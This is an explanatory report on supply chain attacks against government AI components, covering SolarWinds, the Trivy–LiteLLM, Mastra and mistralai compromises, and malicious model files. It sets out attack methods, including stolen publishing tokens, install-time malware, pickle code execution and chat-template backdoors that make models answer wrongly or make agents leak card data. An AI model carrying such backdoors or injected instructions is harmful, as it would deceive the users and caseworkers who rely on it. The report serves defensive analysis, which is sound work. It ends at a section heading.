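# Compromised updates and malicious code in AI components used by governments

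## What an AI component is and how its updates reach government systems

An AI component is any part of an AI system. The best-known component is the trained model, but a working system also needs software to load the model, software to pass requests to it, add-ons that connect it to other systems, and often a service that another company runs on its own computers. Government agencies make few of these components themselves. They download some, buy others as part of larger products, and rent the rest. The makers keep changing the components after delivery, and each change reaches agencies as an update through a channel they already trust.

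A supply chain attack abuses that trust. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the standard definition for software: an attacker gets into a vendor's network and adds malicious code to a product before the vendor sends it to customers. The vendor then distributes the code under its own name, so one altered part can reach dozens of public bodies.

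### The parts of one system

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI document assistant. This is plausible, since Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 17 AI uses at the US Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half of those the agency lists. A claimant uploads pay slips, a tenancy agreement and a doctor's letter. A small model on the agency's own servers sorts the pages and extracts names, dates and amounts. A larger model, run by an outside supplier, drafts a summary, which a caseworker reads before deciding the claim.

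The small model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. To move weights between computers, someone has to save them as a file, which is called serialization. The same weights can be saved in several different files, because outsiders often convert or compress a popular model and upload their own copy. A loading library reads the file and puts the weights into memory.

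The request for a summary takes another route, going first to a gateway, a program that holds the agency's account keys for several model suppliers and forwards each request to one of them. The hosted model then writes the summary on the supplier's machines. Plug-ins let the assistant look up the claim in the case database and file the result there.

| Part | Who makes it | Where the agency gets it | What sets off an update |
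|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An AI company, a university, or a contractor adapting someone else's model | A model registry such as Hugging Face | The maker trains a new version; the agency fetches it by hand, or automatically if its software asks for the latest |
| Model file | The same maker, or a third party who converted the weights | The same registry, sometimes under another account | A new format or a smaller copy, even if the weights' maker has changed nothing |
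| Loading library | An open-source project, often with a company behind it | A package registry such as PyPI | A new release, which the next rebuild picks up unless someone has fixed the version |
| Gateway | A start-up or an open-source project | PyPI, or a ready-to-run software image | Frequent releases, as suppliers launch new models |
| Plug-ins | A contractor, a database vendor or a lone developer | PyPI, npm or a vendor's plug-in store | A change in the connected system, or automatic updating by the store |
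| Hosted model | An AI company | Nowhere; the agency sends requests over the network | The supplier's own decision |

Joint guidance from eight nations divides the whole AI supply chain into six parts, while the table covers only what this one assistant depends on. Even so, the agency probably chose at most two or three of the components listed, and the rest were picked by a contractor or came bundled with something else. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the same problem with AI products in general, whose buyers can see little or nothing of the training data, the weights, or the services that update and host them.

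### How the parts arrive

A registry is a public or private store from which developers download packages or models. PyPI holds packages for the Python programming language, in which most AI software is written, and npm holds packages for JavaScript. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes Hugging Face as the primary global platform since 2019 for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

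According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face hosts over 3 million models and 1 million datasets. It keeps each model in a folder with a full version history, so an agency can request a specific past version instead of the newest. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) reports that the number of models rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. That is roughly 2,500 more a day, and nobody is reviewing that many by hand.

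Use is far more concentrated than supply, though. In its spring review of the site, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the top 200 models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. (Download counts are not user counts, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly.) An attacker who altered one of those 200 models could reach a very large number of systems, but many people are watching these models. If an agency picks an obscure model, such as one adapted for reading tenancy agreements, a compromise would affect few others, but few people would be in a position to notice it.

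Most packages need other software, called dependencies. The dependencies of those dependencies are called transitive dependencies. An agency that installs one gateway may receive dozens of packages, most of them by people its staff have never heard of. Developers usually state a range of acceptable versions for each dependency, and the installer takes the newest one in the range. So a package can change without anyone at the agency asking for an update.

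The maker publishes packages through a release pipeline, an automated system, often called CI/CD, that tests the code, builds the package and uploads it to the registry. To upload, the pipeline needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. Anyone who holds that credential can publish under the project's name. The agency has its own credentials, and many of them are stored on the gateway, which makes the gateway a more attractive target than its modest job suggests.

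An agency can check a file it receives using a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so an agency that knows the right hash can tell whether it has received the right file. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key or identity approved the file. Neither check shows whether the contents are safe, because both pass if someone tampers with the package before the maker computes the hash and applies the signature.

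### Accidents, malicious code and trained-in backdoors

"Vulnerable" can refer to at least three different problems in an AI component, and a tool that finds one may be useless for finding the others.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, usually present by accident. For example, a claimant could crash the server by uploading an oversized file that the assistant's loading library mishandles. Once someone reports the flaw, it goes into public databases, which a scanner can compare with the agency's list of installed versions. The agency then normally fixes the flaw by updating the library.

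Malicious code is code that someone has deliberately placed in a component to harm or spy on its user. An example would be a gateway release that copied the agency's account keys to a stranger's server. A vulnerability scanner will most likely miss the code on the first day because no database lists it yet, so an agency can be harmed by updating promptly. Finding the code requires examining it or watching what the program does when it runs.

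A backdoor in a model is harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the weights to appear only when a trigger is present. For example, the small model might sort documents correctly for years but mark any application as complete if a certain odd phrase appears in the footer. The backdoor consists of slight changes to some of the millions or billions of numbers that any model file contains, so there is no rogue instruction for a malware scanner to find. Looking for a backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour or studying its internals, and both methods are much less mature than code scanning.

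Confusingly, security engineers have long used "backdoor" for something else: a hidden way into ordinary software. The SolarWinds backdoor was of that older kind.

### Hosted models

Unlike in the cases described so far, an agency that uses a hosted model doesn't receive a file. It sends text to the supplier's address and gets text back. The supplier can replace the weights, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, or add a filter, all without changing any of the agency's own files. The agency therefore has no file to hash and no signature to verify. GAO's definition of a supply chain attack fits this case poorly because it involves a vendor sending altered software to customers.

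Many suppliers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of the latest. An agency should do so, but it must take the supplier's word that the version hasn't changed, because it can't directly check the weights. An agency that uses a model to summarize claims can keep a few hundred old claims with summaries that staff have checked, run the claims through the model every week and look for differences. That should catch a change that makes the model generally worse. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the old claims are unlikely to contain the input that triggers it.

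GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four US agencies and found that officials often buy AI as a service, and that commercial developers update their models continually. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a planning tool through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot the agency had not included in its requirements.

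GAO describes no case in which a supplier, or an intruder at a supplier, secretly altered a model that an agency was using. The risk is inferred from how the service works, not from a documented attack on a government.

Hosting also has advantages. Malicious code in a hosted model's file would run on the supplier's computers first, and a large AI company can presumably afford better security staff than a benefits agency can. When the supplier finds a fault, it can fix it for every customer within hours. But an attacker who takes over the supplier can also reach every customer. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a few companies may now supply the assistants that many departments use.

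### How much government AI comes from outside

The best public count is the US federal inventory of AI uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition, which the White House budget office (OMB) published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. The 2025 total isn't in dispute, but growth figures differ. The same article reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings puts the growth at 69%, which implies a starting figure above 2,100.

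The share that comes from outside suppliers is harder to determine because most entries don't list who developed the system. Brookings found that contractors worked on about 63% of the roughly 1,600 systems whose entries do, either alone or with agency staff. The share was 72% for systems in full deployment.

These percentages almost certainly understate the dependence on third parties, for two reasons. First, they measure who assembled each system, not who supplied its parts. A team of civil servants that builds a document assistant "in-house" will still download a loading library, and very likely the weights too. Second, the inventory gives the least detail where agencies rely most on outside suppliers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report AI in off-the-shelf commercial products in consolidated form, on the ground that listing every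 instance would be impracticable. The total also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as FedScoop notes, and about 9% of the uses it includes have been retired.

### SolarWinds, 2020

Governments learned to worry about updates from the SolarWinds case, which did not involve AI. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, software that administrators used to monitor their networks, and much of the US federal government ran it. Officers of Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network, as early as January 2019 according to its chief executive. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) describes how they first inserted harmless test code into Orion to see whether it would go through.

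In February 2020 the attackers began inserting the actual backdoor into Orion. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* describes how they added a few innocuous-looking lines to a regularly run routine in one Orion file. Those lines started a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines, which ran alongside the program without disrupting it and had a name that blended in with the surrounding code. Microsoft infers that the attackers inserted the code before the last stages of the build, which include signing. SolarWinds therefore signed the altered file itself. The discoverers' first report, now on Google Cloud's website, likewise describes the backdoor as part of a component with SolarWinds' digital signature. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from SolarWinds.

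SolarWinds offered the compromised updates for download in the ordinary way from late March to early June 2020. After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks. According to Microsoft, it then shut itself down if it found security analysis tools running, or if the network's name suggested a test network or SolarWinds itself. An agency that tried the update on a test network first might well have seen nothing wrong.

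SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. The backdoor sent back a description of each network it reached, which the attackers used to choose their victims. GAO, citing a National Security Council official, puts the number of federal agencies among them at nine. Future of Privacy Forum's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity*, which names the Departments of Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce, gives a higher figure of more than 200 organisations. The attackers also used techniques other than the Orion backdoor, which may explain part of the gap, but for Orion itself the company's estimate in GAO's report is the better guide. On that estimate, the attackers broke into the networks of about one recipient in 180. The other recipients still had the backdoor in their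 networks and had to find out whether anyone had used it.

In November 2020, about five months after the last compromised version of Orion went out, the security company FireEye detected intruders in its own systems and traced them to the software. No one had caught the compromise by inspecting the update. Federal agencies received emergency orders on 13 December.

The agencies were poorly prepared. That same month GAO had reported on how 23 civilian agencies managed supply chain risk, and D'Souza (2021), in *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, told Congress that none of them had fully adopted all seven basic practices. Only three had full procedures for detecting counterfeit or compromised products before using them. Such procedures might not have protected the other twenty. The file had a genuine signature, came from the genuine supplier and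 stayed inactive on test networks, so an ordinary check before installation would probably have found nothing.

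## How attackers take over the release of an update

The SolarWinds attackers had been inside the company's network for more than a year when their altered update reached customers. The group that published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 needed only one token that let its holder upload new versions to PyPI. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to more than 100 AI models, like the one in the benefits agency's document assistant. The attackers got the token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release pipeline.

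Any tool that runs in a release pipeline can affect what the pipeline publishes, even a tool like Trivy that is not an AI component. An agency that installs LiteLLM therefore depends on two programs made outside government, LiteLLM and Trivy, even if its staff don't know about Trivy.

### The theft from Trivy

Trivy, a tool that Aqua Security maintains, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their release pipelines, where it can often access the credentials used to publish releases.

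Trivy's developers keep its code on GitHub, a site that stores code and runs pipelines. Anyone may propose a change to a public project there, and the project's pipeline can test the proposal automatically. Normally the test has no access to the project's credentials. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, explain that Trivy used a setting that runs a stranger's proposal with the project's privileges. On 27 February 2026, according to BoostSecurity (2026), an attacker exploited this to read the memory of the machine running the test and copy credentials from it. One was the token for a service account (an account for automated tasks) that probably had write access across Aqua's GitHub projects.

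Aqua's team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced the credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, and according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials as they were introduced. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) also concludes that the attacker kept access through credentials that remained valid.

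The attackers used that access in two ways on 19 March. At about 17:43 UTC they redirected version tags. A tag is a label, such as 0.34.0, that points to a particular state of the code, and many pipelines use tags to specify which version to run. On GitHub, someone with write access can point an existing tag at different code. The attackers did this to 76 of the 77 tags of trivy-action, the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines, and to all seven tags of a companion tool. A project that had picked one of these versions years earlier and never updated would still have received the malicious code the next time its pipeline ran.

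The attackers also copied the author, date and description of each original change onto its malicious replacement, according to Aqua Security. But the replacements lacked the GitHub signature that the originals had, and changes dated 2021 came directly after one from March 2026. A person reading the history closely could have noticed these signs, but a pipeline doesn't check for them.

Meanwhile, the attackers published a new release of Trivy itself, version 0.69.4. They changed the build instructions so that the pipeline fetched malicious source files from a lookalike address and skipped a validation step. The project's own release automation then built the program and distributed it through all the usual channels. The malicious version was available from 18:22 to about 21:42 UTC that evening, according to GitHub, while the redirected trivy-action tags stayed in place until about 05:40 the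 next morning.

The malicious script in trivy-action was 204 lines long. Roughly the first half collected credentials and sent them to the attackers. The second half was the genuine scanning code, so the scan finished and produced its normal output, giving users little reason to suspect anything.

The attackers still had access even then, and on 22 March they published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry for ready-to-run software images, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua reports no sign of harm to its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems and adds changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review.

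### How LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials

LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy with a command that fetches the newest version. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found that the script didn't specify a version or check the file's hash, so the pipeline would install a malicious release the next time it ran.

That alone would not necessarily have let attackers steal LiteLLM's credentials. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a hosted pipeline service, and the credentials for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere were stored in that environment as long-lived values that any step could read. The scanner needed access only to the code, but it could also read the token used to publish the release.

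The date of the theft is less certain. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it on 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. This is hard to reconcile with GitHub's times, since Aqua had withdrawn Trivy 0.69.4 on the evening of 19 March. More likely the pipeline ran the bad scanner that evening and the attackers held the token for over four days before using it. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* offers a plausible reason for the wait: the attackers had collected credentials from every project that ran the malicious Trivy, and working through them took time. (Snyk also places the theft in GitHub's pipeline service instead of CircleCI. LiteLLM's own executives are the better authority on that.)

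LiteLLM was one of several projects hit in this way. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from the security scanner Trivy to a self-spreading program on npm, then to KICS, another security scanner, and then to two PyPI packages, LiteLLM and, on 27 March, telnyx. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the campaign spreads when malware in one popular package collects the tokens of developers who install it, and the attackers use some of those tokens to publish the next compromised package.

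The attackers called themselves TeamPCP in the malware, though Aqua notes that the label could be false. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the same encryption key in the malware from the Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM attacks, which is better evidence that one group was behind all three.

### Two malicious versions, thirteen minutes apart

On 24 March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public warning, noted that LiteLLM's GitHub page had no matching release.

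In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs LiteLLM as a gateway server, and it ran when a program loaded the gateway module. A developer who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models, without loading that module, could have the compromised version installed without the malware running.

Version 1.82.8 contained the same addition and a small .pth file. Python reads .pth files every time it starts, mainly to locate packages, but it also executes certain lines of code in them. The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started in the environment where this version was installed, including programs that did not use LiteLLM. It could even run during installation, because pip, the standard installer, is written in Python. The attackers presumably released the second version to reach machines that the first would miss.

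The .pth file also exposed the attackers, because the malware started another copy of Python, which read the file and started another copy, and so on. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, received LiteLLM as a transitive dependency of a plug-in in his code editor at 10:58, six minutes after the upload. His laptop soon froze with about 11,000 processes running. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his investigation with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, whose first answer was that the processes were not malware. With its help, he found the file by 11:40. At 11:58 he confirmed in an isolated environment that PyPI was still serving it, and wrote to the registry.

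FutureSearch calls the runaway copying a bug in the malware. FutureSearch did not add a warning about 1.82.7, the older and less noticeable version, until 12:30. If the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7, they might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The attackers also tried to bury the warning. According to Snyk, 73 hijacked accounts posted 88 comments within 102 seconds under the report of the compromise on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and the attackers then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report as "not planned". Agency staff who checked the page just afterwards would have found the report closed and full of junk comments.

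### What the malware took

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko list what the malware looked for on each machine. The main items were:

- keys for logging in to other servers, and private keys for encrypted connections and private networks;
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, as well as the contents of Amazon's services for storing secrets, which the malware queried directly;
- database passwords, and keys for outside services kept in configuration files;
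- credentials for code repositories, software registries and release pipelines;
- records of past commands, in which people often leave passwords, and the system's file of scrambled passwords;
- cryptocurrency wallets.

The malware encrypted all this so that only the attackers could read it, and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It then tried to install a backdoor of the older kind, a hidden program that regularly checked the attackers' server for new code to run. Many organisations run their services on Kubernetes, software that manages a group of servers as one system. If the malware found the right credentials there, it read every secret stored in the system and tried to install the backdoor on every server in the group.

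Snyk observes that a compromised gateway exposes more than a typical application would, because it holds the suppliers' keys. At the benefits agency, an attacker with those keys could send requests to each supplier at the agency's expense, and perhaps read files the agency had stored with a supplier. The passwords on the same server might also give the attacker access to the case database.

The gateway also handles the text of every request, which at this agency includes pay slips and doctors' letters. Requests aren't on the list of what the March malware took, but an attacker with a working backdoor on the server could probably have collected them later.

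Uninstalling the package doesn't undo any of this, since a stolen key works until someone replaces it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tells anyone who installed or ran either version to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. An agency that runs a gateway therefore needs new keys from every supplier and new passwords for its own systems.

### Who was exposed, and for how long

According to LiteLLM's notice, users may be affected if they installed or upgraded the package with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March without specifying a safe version. Users may also be affected if they built a software image that way during those hours, or if their other software brought in LiteLLM as a dependency. LiteLLM excludes customers of its hosted service, users who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier, and people who installed from the source code on GitHub, which the attackers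 had not altered. It also excludes users of its official ready-made image, because the company specifies the exact versions of the packages in it.

One agency could have been exposed while another running the same LiteLLM gateway was not, depending on how a contractor had set it up. Exposure is hardest to check when LiteLLM was installed as a dependency of another package, because the user may not know it is there. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM directly, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. Packages that depend on it indirectly would add to the number.

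Published figures for the exposure window, the time during which people could download the malicious versions, differ by a factor of more than four.

| Source | End of the window on 24 March (UTC) | Length | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Not given | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | About 13:11, counting from the first upload | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
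| Snyk | About 13:38 | About 3 hours | Not given |

The short figures are almost certainly wrong. They would mean PyPI had quarantined the package, blocking all installation, by about 11:25. But McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, as FutureSearch's own timeline records. PyPI, which carried out the quarantine, puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58, and it is unlikely to have quarantined the package half an hour before anyone reported it. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is the best available, and Snyk's "about three hours" is close to it.

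LiteLLM's advice to check installations up to 16:00 fits any of these figures. Quarantine stops new downloads, but the files were deleted later, and Dholakia and Jaff say that the company and PyPI had finished this by 16:00. An agency investigating its own logs should search the whole period up to 16:00. By FutureSearch's and PyPI's counts, a search of only the first 46 minutes would cover about 40% of the downloads. Copies may also survive inside an organisation after a registry removes the original. GitHub's advisory on Trivy warns that malicious files may remain in caches.

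PyPI estimated from download counts that between 40% and 50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version without anyone having chosen it. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or around 1,700 a minute. During the exposure window, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute.

### A hijacked account: Mastra, June 2026

Attackers can also publish updates through a maintainer's account, without breaking into a pipeline. Mastra is a set of open-source JavaScript packages for building AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks in several steps. On 17 June 2026, someone used one maintainer's npm account to publish new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages, according to Microsoft (2026). Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* (2026) puts the number at 143, with over 30 million combined monthly downloads,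 and describes the account holder as a former contributor. If that's right, the project had left publishing rights with someone who no longer needed them.

The attackers' only change to Mastra's main package was to add one dependency, easy-day-js, an imitation of the date library dayjs, which gets about 57 million downloads a week. The imitation listed dayjs's author as its own and linked to dayjs's source code.

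The attackers published the malicious package in two stages. The first version, released on the morning of 16 June, contained only genuine dayjs code, so a reviewer who examined it that day would have found nothing malicious. The second version, released at 01:01 UTC on 17 June, contained the malware. The altered Mastra packages appeared nineteen minutes later. Their dependency settings accepted the harmless version or any newer one, so the installer picked the version with the malware.

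npm lets a package include a script that runs automatically after installation, and easy-day-js used one to download a second program from the attackers' server. A developer or pipeline that installed Mastra was therefore exposed even if nobody started an agent with it. The second program took browser histories and looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It could also run whatever commands the attackers sent, and Microsoft saw them use this to take full control of some Windows machines.

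Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group, because the servers and the methods used after the break-in matched the group's earlier operations. The group mainly targets financial firms and cryptocurrency. A government agency that installed Mastra that night would probably have been an accidental victim, but it would still have had a hostile state's program on its machines.

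The Mastra compromise fits a pattern that Amazon described a few weeks later. On 29 July 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, linked the compromises of four other npm packages to a single North Korean actor, which press reports identify as Sapphire Sleet. TechRadar dates the compromise of typo-crypto to March 2025, those of debug and chalk to September 2025, and that of axios to March 2026. The evidence included shared control servers, reused code and the same method of running a script at installation. According to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*, Amazon had medium confidence in the attribution, making it weaker than Microsoft's claim about Mastra. Amazon's list does not include Mastra.

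None of the four is an AI component, but AI systems written in JavaScript also use general-purpose packages. Axios, which programs use to send web requests, is downloaded more than 100 million times a week, and The Stack reports that over 170,000 other packages depend on it. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, called this approach "far more efficient than targeting organizations one at a time". He was describing a group that wants money, but the same efficiency would also suit a group that wanted access to governments.

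### A supplier's own package: mistralai, May 2026

The third case involved mistralai, a Python package that the French AI company Mistral publishes for sending requests to its hosted models. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security found that version 2.4.6 was malicious. It was part of a campaign nicknamed "Mini Shai-Hulud", in which attackers also released malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and one other PyPI package, according to a notice from LiteLLM (2026).

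LiteLLM published the notice to tell its users that they were safe. Its gateway can send requests to Mistral's models, but it contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads the mistralai package. An agency that sent its requests through LiteLLM could have used Mistral's models all day on 11 May without being exposed, while one that used the same models through Mistral's own package might have had to replace its credentials. A list of the models an agency used wouldn't have shown whether the agency was exposed.

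The malware in mistralai, like that in LiteLLM 1.82.7, ran when a program loaded the package, so an agency has to find out both where the bad version was installed and whether any program then loaded it. If the records don't show whether one did, it is safest to assume that one did. For Mastra, it is enough to find out where the bad version was installed.

### Why normal checks missed these releases

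Malware on PyPI usually arrives as a new package, often named with a misspelling of a popular one, and a careful developer can avoid it by checking the name. Checking the name does not help against malware injected into packages already in wide use, which PyPI distinguishes from the usual kind. Someone who typed "litellm" correctly on the morning of 24 March received the real LiteLLM project's latest file, with malware in it. The Mastra attack did involve a lookalike name, but it belonged to a dependency, so no user had to type it.

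The attackers also used genuine accounts. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required everyone who publishes packages to complete a second login step, such as entering a code from a phone. Pipelines can't enter codes, so they use tokens instead, and a stolen token works without the second step. The attackers' upload therefore looked like any other LiteLLM release to PyPI.

Checking hashes would not have helped, because the registry supplied a hash that matched the malicious file. According to Snyk, version 1.82.8 included its .pth file, with the correct hash, in its own list of files and would have passed pip's strictest hash check. An agency that required the hash of an earlier version would have been safe, but only because it would not have received the new version.

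Vulnerability scanners had no entry to look up in the US national database while the malicious Trivy release was available. The compromise was given a number, but it only appeared there on 23 March, four days after the attack and long after the release had gone. Voss, a developer who wrote about the Mastra attack, argues that a hijacked account never gets a number in the public lists of flaws because it isn't a defect in the software, but the Trivy compromise is an exception.

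Some malicious releases could be spotted by comparing them with how the project usually published. LiteLLM's two malicious versions had no counterpart on GitHub. Every earlier version of the main Mastra package had come from the project's automated pipeline, but a person using an anonymous email service published the malicious one by hand, and Microsoft noticed the attack through this difference. Package installers don't make such comparisons by default, and the comparisons wouldn't always reveal an attack. Trivy 0.69.4 and another malicious version of LiteLLM, released in October 2026, both came from their projects' own pipelines.

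## Malicious code in model files and in the code around them

Model files can contain malware, just as programs such as LiteLLM, Mastra and mistralai can. A model file consists mostly of numbers, but many formats also store instructions, which a computer carries out when it loads the file. If a contractor downloaded a malicious copy of the small model that sorts the benefits agency's documents, the attacker's code could run when the file was loaded, before the model sorted any documents.

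### What happens when a program loads a model

The best-known format of this kind is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. Most of the instructions are routine, such as making a list and putting numbers in it. The risky ones import a function from software on the machine, call it, or alter an existing object. Genuine models need these too, since rebuilding one layer of a neural network can mean importing the layer's definition and calling it. But pickle doesn't limit which functions a file can import, so a malicious file can import the function that runs system commands and call it with the attacker's chosen command.

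Suppose the agency's server loads a pickle-based model without any restrictions, using PyTorch, a common library for building and running models:

1. PyTorch opens the file, which is often a ZIP archive, and finds the pickle instructions inside.
2. Python carries out the instructions in order. If one of them runs the attacker's command, it does so here, with the same access to the server as the program that is loading the model.
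3. Python returns the finished model. If the attacker added the command to a genuine model, the model may work perfectly.
4. The program gives the model its first document and receives a prediction.

Some malicious model files do nothing until someone runs the loaded model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. Of these, 22 acted during loading and 19 acted only when the researchers ran the loaded model. A test that only loaded the files would have missed almost half of them.

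One of the 41 models appeared on 27 March 2026. Its uploader presented it as a version of the language model Qwen2, which should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10 KB. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. The file was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Another file was disguised as a small add-on for adapting a model. It collected details of the machine and its environment variables, where administrators often keep credentials, and sent them to outside servers. Ali and Case don't identify any victims, in government or elsewhere, and a download doesn't prove that anyone loaded the file.

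An agency can't treat the use of pickle alone as a sign of an attack. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular model folders created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including folders published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### Code elsewhere in the download

Some models have an unusual design that standard libraries don't support, so the publisher supplies a loading script. PyTorch Hub, a sharing service built into PyTorch, downloads the publisher's code from GitHub and runs it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues found in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that it does so without any security scan or integrity check. An attacker can therefore put malicious code directly in the script, without exploiting the file format.

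Attackers can also put malicious code in a script that runs after installation or in a preprocessing step, which prepares each input for the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns of both in guidance it published with agencies from seven other countries. At the benefits agency, a preprocessing step might straighten and resize scanned pages. Malicious code there would run on every claimant's documents.

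A model's layers can contain code as well. Keras, another library for building models, has a "Lambda" layer that can hold any Python expression. The related library TensorFlow saves a model as a network of operations, some of which can read files or contact other computers. Attackers can combine these operations to leak a file or open a shell. Ali and Case found that two scanners raised warnings about such models, but gave the same warnings for harmless models that used the same operations.

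Malware can even be stored in the weights. An attacker changes the last digits of many weights so that together they spell out a program, which barely affects the model's answers. The hidden program can't run from there, since loading the weights only puts slightly different numbers into memory. A separate program has to extract it and start it. That extractor could be a pickle instruction, a loading script or a malicious package that arrived some other way. The weights serve to get the bulk of the malware past antivirus software, which typically doesn't check them. (A trained-in backdoor also involves altered weights, but there the alteration changes what the model itself does.)

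### Chat templates

Developers train a chat model on conversations in a particular layout, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. A chat template is a small program that puts a user's text into that layout, and it runs on every request. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is in the same file as the weights.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, put backdoors in existing models by adding fewer than ten lines to their chat templates, without changing the weights. The added lines checked whether the user's message contained a certain phrase and, if it did, inserted a hidden instruction ahead of everything else in the model's input.

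They tested 18 models on 500 factual questions, using the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase. With both the altered template and the phrase, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the other conditions, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. A caseworker would have no reason to doubt a summary with that kind of error.

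The same method worked on AI agents. In all four trials that reached the checkout page, a shopping agent with an altered template sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. Four trials is very few, but 2,268 runs on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, showed the same pattern. The hidden instruction succeeded in 19% to 69% of runs with the phrase, depending on the model, and in less than 1% of runs without it.

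Hugging Face's scans raised no warning about an altered model that the researchers uploaded. The scanners look for unsafe code, and the lines added to the model's template only arranged text, as templates normally do. For the same reason, running the template in a restricted environment doesn't help.

A template is readable text, so an agency can extract it from the file and compare it with the original developer's published version. Fogel and colleagues object that organisations often customize their templates, so the comparison would raise too many false alarms. That is a serious problem for a registry, but less so for an agency that keeps a record of its own changes. A registry could probably do more too, since by the researchers' count the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contain only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review each one. Two of the four researchers,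 including Fogel, work for Pillar Security, which sells AI security products and so benefits from attention to such gaps, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

### Formats and loading modes that exclude code

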